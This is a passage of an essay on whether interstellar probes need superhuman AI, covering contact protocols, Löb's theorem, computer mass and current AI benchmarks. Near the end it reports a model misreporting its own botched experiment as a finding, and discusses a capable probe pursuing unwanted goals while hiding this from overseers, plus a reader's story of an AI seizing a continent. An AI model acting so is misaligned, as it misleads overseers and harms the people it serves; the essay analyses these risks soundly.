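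An orbiter also must not fall onto a closed planet after breaking down. COSPAR accepts a Mars orbiter if the chance of a crash is at most 1 per cent in the first 20 years after launch and 5 per cent in the next 30. A probe that waits 200 years for advice would need a much more stable orbit, and should move to it while its engines still work.

Gros (2019), in *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ*, proposes looser orders for a mission to seed lifeless planets with microbes from Earth. The probe would not seed a planet if it detected life there from orbit, and people would put the whole planetary system off limits if an earlier fly-by had found complex life. Gros admits that very sparse life is hard to rule out, as Mars shows, so somebody would have to decide how confident the probe must be that a planet is lifeless.

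He also argues that protecting simple life for scientific reasons matters less at other stars, because people will probably never study it on site. His probes travel at a three-hundredth of the speed of light and would take about 1,300 years to reach Proxima. The argument is weaker for a faster probe with a lander, which could do the study itself.

### False alarms and missed life

Suppose probes examine 10,000 bodies, of which 100 have life. Their test detects life on 99 per cent of the bodies that have it and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of lifeless bodies.

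| | Test finds life | Test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bodies with life | 99 | 1 |
| 9,900 lifeless bodies | 495 | 9,405 |

Five out of six alarms are false. Only one of the 9,406 bodies that test negative has life, but a probe that lands on that one might contaminate it permanently. If life is hidden underground, the test might detect only 10 per cent of cases. Then 90 of the bodies that test negative would have life, and a negative result would hardly change the odds that a body has life.

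Let p be the chance that a body has life, H the harm of landing on a living world, and D the loss from staying away from a lifeless one. Landing is the better choice only if pH is less than (1 − p)D, which means

p < D/(H + D).

If people consider contamination 1,000 times as bad as a missed landing, the probe may land when p is below 1 in 1,001, and the bodies that passed the better test qualify. If they consider it 100,000 times as bad, none of those bodies qualify. A more capable probe could estimate p more accurately, but the ratio of H to D depends on what people value, which they can debate before launch.

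Oxygen could often be a false sign of life on planets around small red stars such as Proxima. Gros writes that these planets may stay extremely hot for a long time while the star is young. Ultraviolet light splits their water, the hydrogen escapes, and much of the oxygen stays behind. A probe that took oxygen as proof of life might therefore avoid a sterile planet.

Even if a probe has correctly detected life, staying away means giving up the chance to study it on site. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) lists such study as one of four main scientific reasons to send a probe.

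### How Bracewell's probe would start a conversation

Contact with a civilization would make more complicated demands. Bracewell imagined an armoured probe that drew its power from the star and orbited where temperatures suited life. It would make contact in stages:

1. It listens for radio signals and repeats them back, so that the inhabitants hear echoes delayed by seconds or minutes.
2. The inhabitants repeat an echo, which tells the probe that somebody has noticed it.
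3. It runs tests to rule out an accident and to find out how sensitive their receivers are and how wide a range of frequencies they can use.
4. It begins its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation, and checks now and then that it has not set below their horizon.
5. The inhabitants teach it their language, perhaps by sending a picture dictionary.

Ordinary software could handle everything up to the message. Learning an alien language and using it well is a much stronger reason to give a probe general intelligence, although Bracewell thought this would be no problem once the two sides were in touch. According to Hein and Baxter, he later suggested that the probe might have to choose a competent worldwide body to talk to, such as NASA, to avoid stirring up rivalries.

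Bracewell was describing a probe that another civilization might send to us. He expected its makers to belong to a chain of civilizations with long experience of contacting newcomers. The designers of humanity's first contact probe would have no such experience to put into it.

### Rules for replying

Since 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) has had rules for scientists who detect a signal. Under the latest version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), scientists should first try to confirm the signal, ideally with different instruments run by more than one organization. They should then tell the public and the United Nations, and should not reply until international consultations on a reply have taken place. The rules also cover alien artefacts.

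The IAA wrote these rules for researchers, but "do not reply" would also work as a standing order for a probe. It would stop Bracewell's probe at the first stage, because an echo is a reply. The rules do not cover messages sent before anyone has detected a civilization, so they would not stop a probe from broadcasting to a planet that seemed silent. Independent confirmation would be harder to arrange. A single probe could send its raw data home for others to check, but if the signal was too weak to detect from Earth, nobody else could observe it directly.

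Nobody has yet agreed how the consultations would work. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the clause on replies went through stronger and weaker drafts, and that the procedures still had to be written. The IAA (2026) said the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. According to Garrett and colleagues, the organizers invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses on its content.

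Hein and Baxter want a wider agreement before anyone launches a contact probe. The public would debate how to balance the opportunities of contact against the risks, and the result would guide the probe's AI. Hein and Baxter suggest that the probe must not harm the other culture by interfering with it, and must not endanger humanity, for instance by revealing where Earth is.

These mandates could conflict with other things people value. If the probe saw an asteroid heading for an inhabited planet, warning the inhabitants would interfere with them and reveal the probe, but staying silent might let them die. People could settle that case in advance through public debate, but they would surely fail to anticipate others.

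Ellery concludes in his 2023 slides that current AI cannot support encounters with biological aliens, because it does not weigh values as people do. In particular, people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and he thinks they evolved to do so for good reason.

Engineers could program that aversion to losses directly. Suppose an action has equal chances of gaining 10 units of value and losing 8. It gains 1 on average, so a simple calculation favours it. If losses count double, the average becomes −3 and the probe declines. A good envoy would also need to recognize everything that people would count as a loss, which is much harder to program. Ellery's objection is therefore a reason to want humanlike values on board, which even a superhuman machine might lack.

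### Can a probe prove that an alien machine is safe?

Hein and Baxter use Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to argue that a probe could never prove that a more intelligent alien machine would react safely, even if the probe had a complete copy of the machine's program.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems of reasoning that can do arithmetic and describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove the statement "if this system proves X, then X is true", then it can also prove X. For example, a consistent system cannot prove that 0 = 1, so it cannot prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. It therefore cannot prove that it is consistent, or that everything it proves is true.

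Hein and Baxter apply the theorem like this:

1. Let X be "the alien program is safe". The probe runs a program called ProofSeeker, which searches for a proof of X and halts if it finds one.
2. Let L(X) be "if ProofSeeker halts, then X is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, if the probe can prove L(X), it can prove X.
4. The probe reasons less powerfully than the alien program, so it cannot prove X.
5. It therefore cannot prove L(X), and cannot show that the alien machine will react safely.

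The argument fails because step 4 assumes its conclusion. Löb's theorem does not compare a program's intelligence with its examiner's, and it does not state that X has no proof.

A weak examiner can sometimes prove things about a powerful program. For example, if a program's last few lines delete the results of a year of brilliant reasoning without sending any output, someone who reads only those lines might be able to prove that the program never sends a message. The aliens could also supply a proof that their program is safe, since checking a proof usually takes much less ability than finding one.

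Hein and Baxter borrowed Löb's theorem from the problem of an AI designing a more capable successor, where it is more relevant. Such an AI may want to trust whatever its successor proves, which requires something like the general guarantee that the theorem rules out. A probe doesn't need that guarantee, because it can talk to an alien machine without accepting the machine's proofs.

Rice's theorem comes closer to what they need. It shows that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour. But this limit holds for stupid programs as well as clever ones, and it applies even to a superhuman examiner. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving how one particular program behaves.

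In practice, the probe would probably never see the code, and "safe" would be very hard to define precisely enough to prove anything. Hein and Baxter are therefore right that the probe would have no guarantee, but people deal with strangers every day without one. A chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's next move still knows that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour. Without understanding the other side's plans, a probe could likewise rely on the light-speed limit, keep its distance, carry no map to Earth and refuse to run any program it receives.

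### Different goals and common interests

Hein and Baxter also argue that one probe and one alien agent would "necessarily" be competitors. They reason that the two would almost certainly have different reward functions, and so score outcomes differently, and that agents cooperate only when their reward functions are the same.

Agents with different rewards can still want the same outcome. Suppose the probe wants a map of the local planets and the aliens want recordings of music from Earth. Trading is worth 3 points to the probe and 2 to the aliens, and not trading is worth nothing to either, so both do best by trading. In a strictly competitive game, by contrast, whatever one side gains, the other loses. In the same section, Hein and Baxter also mention coordination games, which need only two agents.

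This doesn't mean aliens would be friendly. They might want the same asteroid as the probe, or attack because they fear its makers. But a probe programmed to treat every stranger as a competitor could miss a good trade or provoke a fight neither side wanted.

### Talking or staying silent

A highly intelligent envoy could start talking as soon as it found another civilization. Alternatively, a probe could observe silently and report home. Bracewell's simple listening device would have done this, passing its news back from star to star. Miletić's probe would also watch passively before making contact, and a reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that a probe attract attention only if the risks and benefits met criteria set beforehand.

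The silent probe needs much less intelligence because people at home can do most of the interpretation. A false alarm also matters less. In Greg Bear's novel *Queen of Angels*, described by Hein and Baxter, a probe mistakes circular structures on a planet for alien artefacts and later discovers the error. A silent probe could make this mistake without affecting anybody on the planet.

Silence costs time, and how much this matters depends on how long civilizations last. Bracewell's 1960 paper considers two cases:

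| | Civilizations are common | Civilizations are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the Galaxy more advanced than ours | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Distance to the nearest | 100 light-years | 2,000 light-years |
| Average lifetime beyond our level | 5 million years | 500 years |
| Wait for an answer from home | 200 years | 4,000 years |

If civilizations are common, 200 years of silence is a tiny part of their history, and people could use that time to decide whether to reply or to transmit a more capable mind to the probe. If they are rare and short-lived, both the inhabitants and the probe's makers would probably be gone before an answer came. A probe that could talk without permission would then have an advantage, as long as it was already waiting when the civilization arose.

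A probe that reports home may also reveal Earth's location. Miletić points out that a local probe need not reveal this, but a reporting probe has to aim a transmitter at Earth or at a relay. A narrow beam would be harder to intercept, and the probe could wait to transmit until the planet was well outside the beam.

### When the other side has noticed

Silence works less well once the inhabitants have seen the probe, perhaps because it lit up their sky while braking. They may take its silence for hostility, or send a ship to collect the probe.

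The makers could prepare a holding message for this case. It might use pictures to explain that the probe is a machine that means no harm, and that its makers will need a certain number of years to answer. A civilization with radio would understand the delay. The IAA's rule would forbid even this message, so the public policy would need an exception. If somebody tried to seize the probe, it could erase its records of home and move away. Hein and Baxter also list self-destruction as an option if the aliens are hostile, but an explosion near a visiting ship could look like an attack.

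Prepared responses would fail if the other side demanded to negotiate and would not wait for a reply from Earth. For example, the probe might have damaged something valuable, and the inhabitants might threaten to retaliate against later probes. An envoy with general intelligence would then be much more useful than a recorded message, so this is one of the best cases for step 4.

Whether superhuman judgment would help further depends on whom the probe meets. An envoy somewhat wiser than the best human diplomats might still be no match for a civilization millions of years ahead of ours. If that civilization wanted to talk, it could probably do most of the interpreting needed to understand a simpler probe, especially if it had the long experience that Bracewell expected.

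Superhuman judgment would help most with a civilization roughly equal to ours, where learning the language faster or making a better offer might prevent a fight. But any promise the probe made on its makers' behalf would be risky. If it promised at a star 100 light-years away that no more probes would come, people at home would not hear of the promise for a century, and might already have launched the next one by then.

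## If a general mind is needed, must it be superhuman?

A probe would probably need general intelligence to negotiate without waiting for Earth, raise children, or run a long series of experiments in a few months. Step 5 is the further claim that human-level intelligence would not be enough.

Loose terms make it easy to move from a general mind to a superhuman one without noticing. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, introduces "artificial general intelligence" as intelligence superior to that of people today. He later says that some problems need human-level intelligence, that exploring a star system might be one of them, and that a probe would then need artificial general intelligence. Under his first definition, the probe would need a superhuman mind for work that requires only human-level intelligence.

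### Five ways to be better than people

A machine can exceed people in speed, breadth of expertise, quality of judgment, reliability over centuries, or skill against rivals. Communication delays create a need for only some of these.

**Speed.** Light-lag forces a probe to make urgent decisions on board, but local events determine how fast it has to make them. A landing takes minutes whether the planet orbits the Sun or Proxima Centauri. Narrow software can usually react in time, though a probe might sometimes need general understanding quickly, as the Mars lander Schiaparelli did in the 30 seconds before it dropped its parachute. A human-level program running at ten times human speed could decide about as well in those 30 seconds as a person could in five minutes.

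An engineer at home who doesn't understand an alloy can call a metallurgist, but a probe that needs a quick answer can't do this because of light-lag. A lone mind running a factory would have to know about mining, chemistry, computing, orbits and much else, which is more than any one person knows. Delay therefore creates a need for broader expertise than any individual has, but the probe only has to match the right specialist in each subject.

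**Quality of judgment.** Distance makes a probe's mistakes more serious because nobody at home can correct them quickly. A defender of step 5 can build a good argument on this, although distance doesn't make a problem at the star any harder to understand.

**Reliability over centuries.** A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away, while a signal takes 200 years to get there and back. Most of the wear therefore comes from the slow journey, while the signal delay limits how much help Earth can give. A machine that still worked properly after 1,000 years would have outlasted every person, but it wouldn't need to be cleverer than any of them, just as a pocket calculator is more reliable at long division than the best mathematician without understanding anything.

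How much skill a probe needs against a rival depends on who the rival is. A probe from another civilization would be just as cut off from its own home. The inhabitants of a planet would have an advantage because they could consult all their experts, while light-lag would keep the probe from consulting its own in time. Superhuman ability might make up for this disadvantage against a civilization like ours, but perhaps not against a far more advanced one.

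### One probe in place of a ground team

Hundreds of people may design, fly and repair a spacecraft. They specialize, check each other's work and send corrections when they get something wrong. A lone probe would have to replace the whole team, might wait years for a correction, and might have only one chance to land. It seems reasonable to expect that the probe would have to be better than any of the people it replaced.

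Suppose a mission depends on 100 decisions, and a capable person has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one fatally wrong. If colleagues catch nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance of surviving all 100 decisions is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90 per cent. Without colleagues, it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance, a lone probe would have to make a tenth as many fatal mistakes as the capable person.

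More generally, if a decision-maker makes a fatal mistake in each decision with probability e, and others catch a share c of these mistakes in time, the chance of surviving n independent decisions is (1 − e(1 − c))<sup>n</sup>. Light-lag lowers c, and the probe can compensate by lowering e. This is the best argument for step 5, because it connects the delay to a need for better judgment.

But a ground team consists of human-level minds, and a probe could carry several human-level programs that checked each other's decisions. Hein describes a "hive-mind" probe in which many independent agents collaborate or compete, and a reader of Centauri Dreams suggested sending a crew of specialised AIs. If the onboard programs also caught nine in ten fatal mistakes, the chance of success would return to 90 per cent without any of them being superhuman.

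Copies of one program might not catch many of each other's mistakes, because they share them and may also judge their own work too kindly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent AI models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A crew of separately developed programs would be safer than a hundred copies of one, though developers who use similar data and methods may still produce programs that make similar mistakes.

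A defender of step 5 could also object that a crew of a hundred expert programs would make better decisions than any single expert, so the crew would be superhuman. By that standard, a good ground team is already superhuman. The probe would replace an ability its makers have at home, and would not need a mind beyond human understanding. But a civilization that feared superintelligence might also fear a large crew, especially if its members thought much faster than people and nobody could supervise them.

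One mind could also do the work of many if it had enough time. Work that takes 100 people a month would take one person with all their skills 100 months, or a little over eight years. At Proxima, that is about as long as one exchange with Earth. A probe in a stable orbit could work this slowly on many problems, but not on urgent ones such as a leaking tank. If its program ran at ten times human speed, the same work would take ten months.

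The worry about having only one chance applies mainly to landings and other irreversible steps. Carrying spare landers or waiting longer in orbit would reduce this worry without requiring a better mind.

### The weight of a human-level computer

Hein estimated how heavy a computer would have to be to match a human brain. His forecast for 2050 goes as follows:

1. He takes the brain's computing power to be 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.
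2. He starts from an existing supercomputer that performed 0.025 trillion operations per second for each kilogram of its mass.
3. He assumes that this will improve by a factor of 100,000 by 2050, to 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per kilogram.
4. Dividing 10<sup>20</sup> by this figure gives a computer of 40 tonnes.
5. He allows 100 megawatts of power. Solar cells that produce a kilowatt per kilogram add 100 tonnes, and radiators to shed the heat add another 100.
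6. Other equipment adds 20 tonnes, for a total of 260.

This total includes only the part of the spacecraft that reaches the star. It is a little over half the 450-tonne payload of Daedalus.

For comparison, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI processors introduced in 2024, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and uses about 120 kilowatts. Its speed depends on how precise each operation has to be. It performs about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing, and about 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> with the 8-bit numbers that many AI models can use. Using Hein's figures for solar cells and radiators, a machine with 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would need:

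| Hardware | Computer | Power | Solar cells and radiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hein's forecast for 2050 | 40 tonnes | 100 megawatts | 200 tonnes |
| Present racks, 64-bit | About 47,000 tonnes | About 4,200 megawatts | About 8,300 tonnes |
| Present racks, 8-bit | About 380 tonnes | About 33 megawatts | About 67 tonnes |

Present hardware is within a factor of ten of the computer mass that Hein forecast for 2050 if 8-bit operations are enough, but more than a thousand times too heavy if they are not. Racks on Earth also rely on technicians to replace failed parts and are not designed to survive decades of radiation in space.

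The figure of 10<sup>20</sup> is very uncertain. The brain runs on about 25 watts, but Hein cites estimates of one megawatt to 100 gigawatts for simulating it. Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that operations per second don't measure intelligence, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic much faster than a person. A general-purpose AI model also doesn't have to imitate a brain. Large models that anyone can download already run on a single rack, so a computer for useful general intelligence may be much lighter than Hein's.

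Transporting one human would take roughly 100 tonnes, and Hein and Baxter expect a computer with human abilities to become competitive with that mass between 2050 and 2060. A hundred human specialists would need about 10,000 tonnes, while a hundred programs could take turns on one computer. They suggest that the payload could shrink to about one kilogram if computing power per kilogram kept improving until 2090. They note that this improvement would tempt the probe's makers to keep postponing the launch for a lighter payload.

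### What AI could do by December 2026

AI has already surpassed the best human experts in some fields. One recent achievement is a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since the nineteenth century. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions this proof and then describes how leading models sometimes fail at tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming.

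One study tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in groups of four close variants, based on originals that at least one model had answered wrongly during development. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants. All five scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

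A person using one of these models on Earth can notice a strange answer and ask again, but a probe that mistakes a boulder for a shadow while landing may not get another try, and nobody will be there to reset it. A machine that makes each decision correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 100 decisions right in a row. For a 90 per cent chance of getting 10,000 right in a row, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 95,000 decisions.

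These figures don't predict how often a probe would fail, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble for models, and most wrong decisions on a spacecraft would not be fatal. Engineers can make a system more reliable without making it more intelligent. If a model answers each question three times and takes the majority answer, an error rate of 3 per cent falls to about 0.3 per cent, provided the errors are independent. Voting doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. A lander would therefore need a different kind of check, such as radar.

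Researchers also measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a stated chance of success, often 50 per cent. Task length is the time a human expert takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the 50 per cent horizon on mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that researchers can check.

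At about 2,000 working hours a year, an engineer could do 17,000 hours of work during one exchange with Proxima. That is about 630 times 27 hours, and models would reach it in just under three years if the doubling continued. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but this would move the date by only about four months.

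There are better reasons to doubt the extrapolation. A 50 per cent chance of success is far too low for a repair that could destroy the probe. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Real work is messier than test problems, and repairing a damaged starship would be even messier.

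AI models are weaker at judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Hong's tests, none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

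In an earlier round of these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A probe that set up an instrument badly could likewise report a false discovery, and people at home might spend years planning the next mission around it. They would have a better chance of catching the mistake if the probe also sent its settings and some raw data.

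Some results are more encouraging for a probe in an unfamiliar place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players must work out without instructions. The model beat the human standard for efficiency on 96 per cent of the levels. People designed those games to be solvable, and the problems on an unfamiliar planet may not be, but the result weakens the claim that AI can handle only situations like those in its training. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says Anthropic's newest model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He excludes work in the physical world, which would be a large part of a probe's job.

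Real AI systems have developed unevenly, and can prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove before they can reliably count everyday objects. Steps 4 and 5 suggest that a machine first reaches the human level and then passes it, but a probe's makers might have AI with superhuman abilities long before they had a machine they could trust to do an ordinary engineer's job alone for ten years.

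### Intelligence that stays at home

People who say that only a superintelligence could explore another star may be thinking of the work of designing the probe. A designer has to foresee faults, invent durable machines and test thousands of plans. The finished probe doesn't need these abilities, just as an implanted defibrillator doesn't need its engineers' expertise.

AI already speeds up some engineering on Earth. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. This was a single computing task, so it doesn't show how much AI would speed up starship engineering. But any such gain would help the probe without adding to its mass.

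Keeping the more capable system at home has other advantages. The system can use far more power there, and people can test its designs, compare them with those of other systems and reject any they don't trust. Engineers can also use it to write the probe's software updates. Work that can't wait for instructions from home, such as a quick series of experiments, still needs intelligence on board, but no more than a good human scientist has.

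People could quite plausibly design a fly-by or survey probe without superintelligence. Human engineers built Voyager 1 with the tools of the 1970s, and it has lasted for 49 years. A civilization need not finish its first interstellar probe within one lifetime, and its engineers can use narrow programs to help with the calculations. It is much less clear whether people could design a factory that copies itself from raw rock or a machine that raises children, because nobody has produced a complete working design for either.

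Superintelligence would not remove every obstacle to designing these machines. To find out whether a valve lasts 500 years, engineers have to either wait 500 years or use a faster test, such as heating the valve to speed up its ageing. The faster test may miss a slow chemical change that happens only in the cold. A more intelligent designer might choose better tests, but would still need evidence about how the materials behave.

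A civilization wary of superintelligence must therefore decide separately whether to use it at home and whether to put it on a probe. Using it only at home would let people check its work before relying on it. If the civilization did neither, it might have to give up the most ambitious missions because it could not design them, rather than because of communication delays.

Greater ability also doesn't ensure that a probe will do what its makers want. A machine could score highly on Hein and Baxter's measure of goal achievement while pursuing goals its makers would hate. If their instructions leave out something they care about, a more capable probe may be better at achieving the stated goal in ways that harm what they left out. It may also be better at hiding this, since people at home know only what it reports. One reader of Centauri Dreams imagined an AI that was supposed to prepare a planet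 for settlers but became more interested in its own digital world. When the settlers arrived a century later, they found most of a continent covered in machinery for digital beings, with robots to defend it. Building all this would have taken great ability, and a less capable AI might have left more of the continent free for the settlers.
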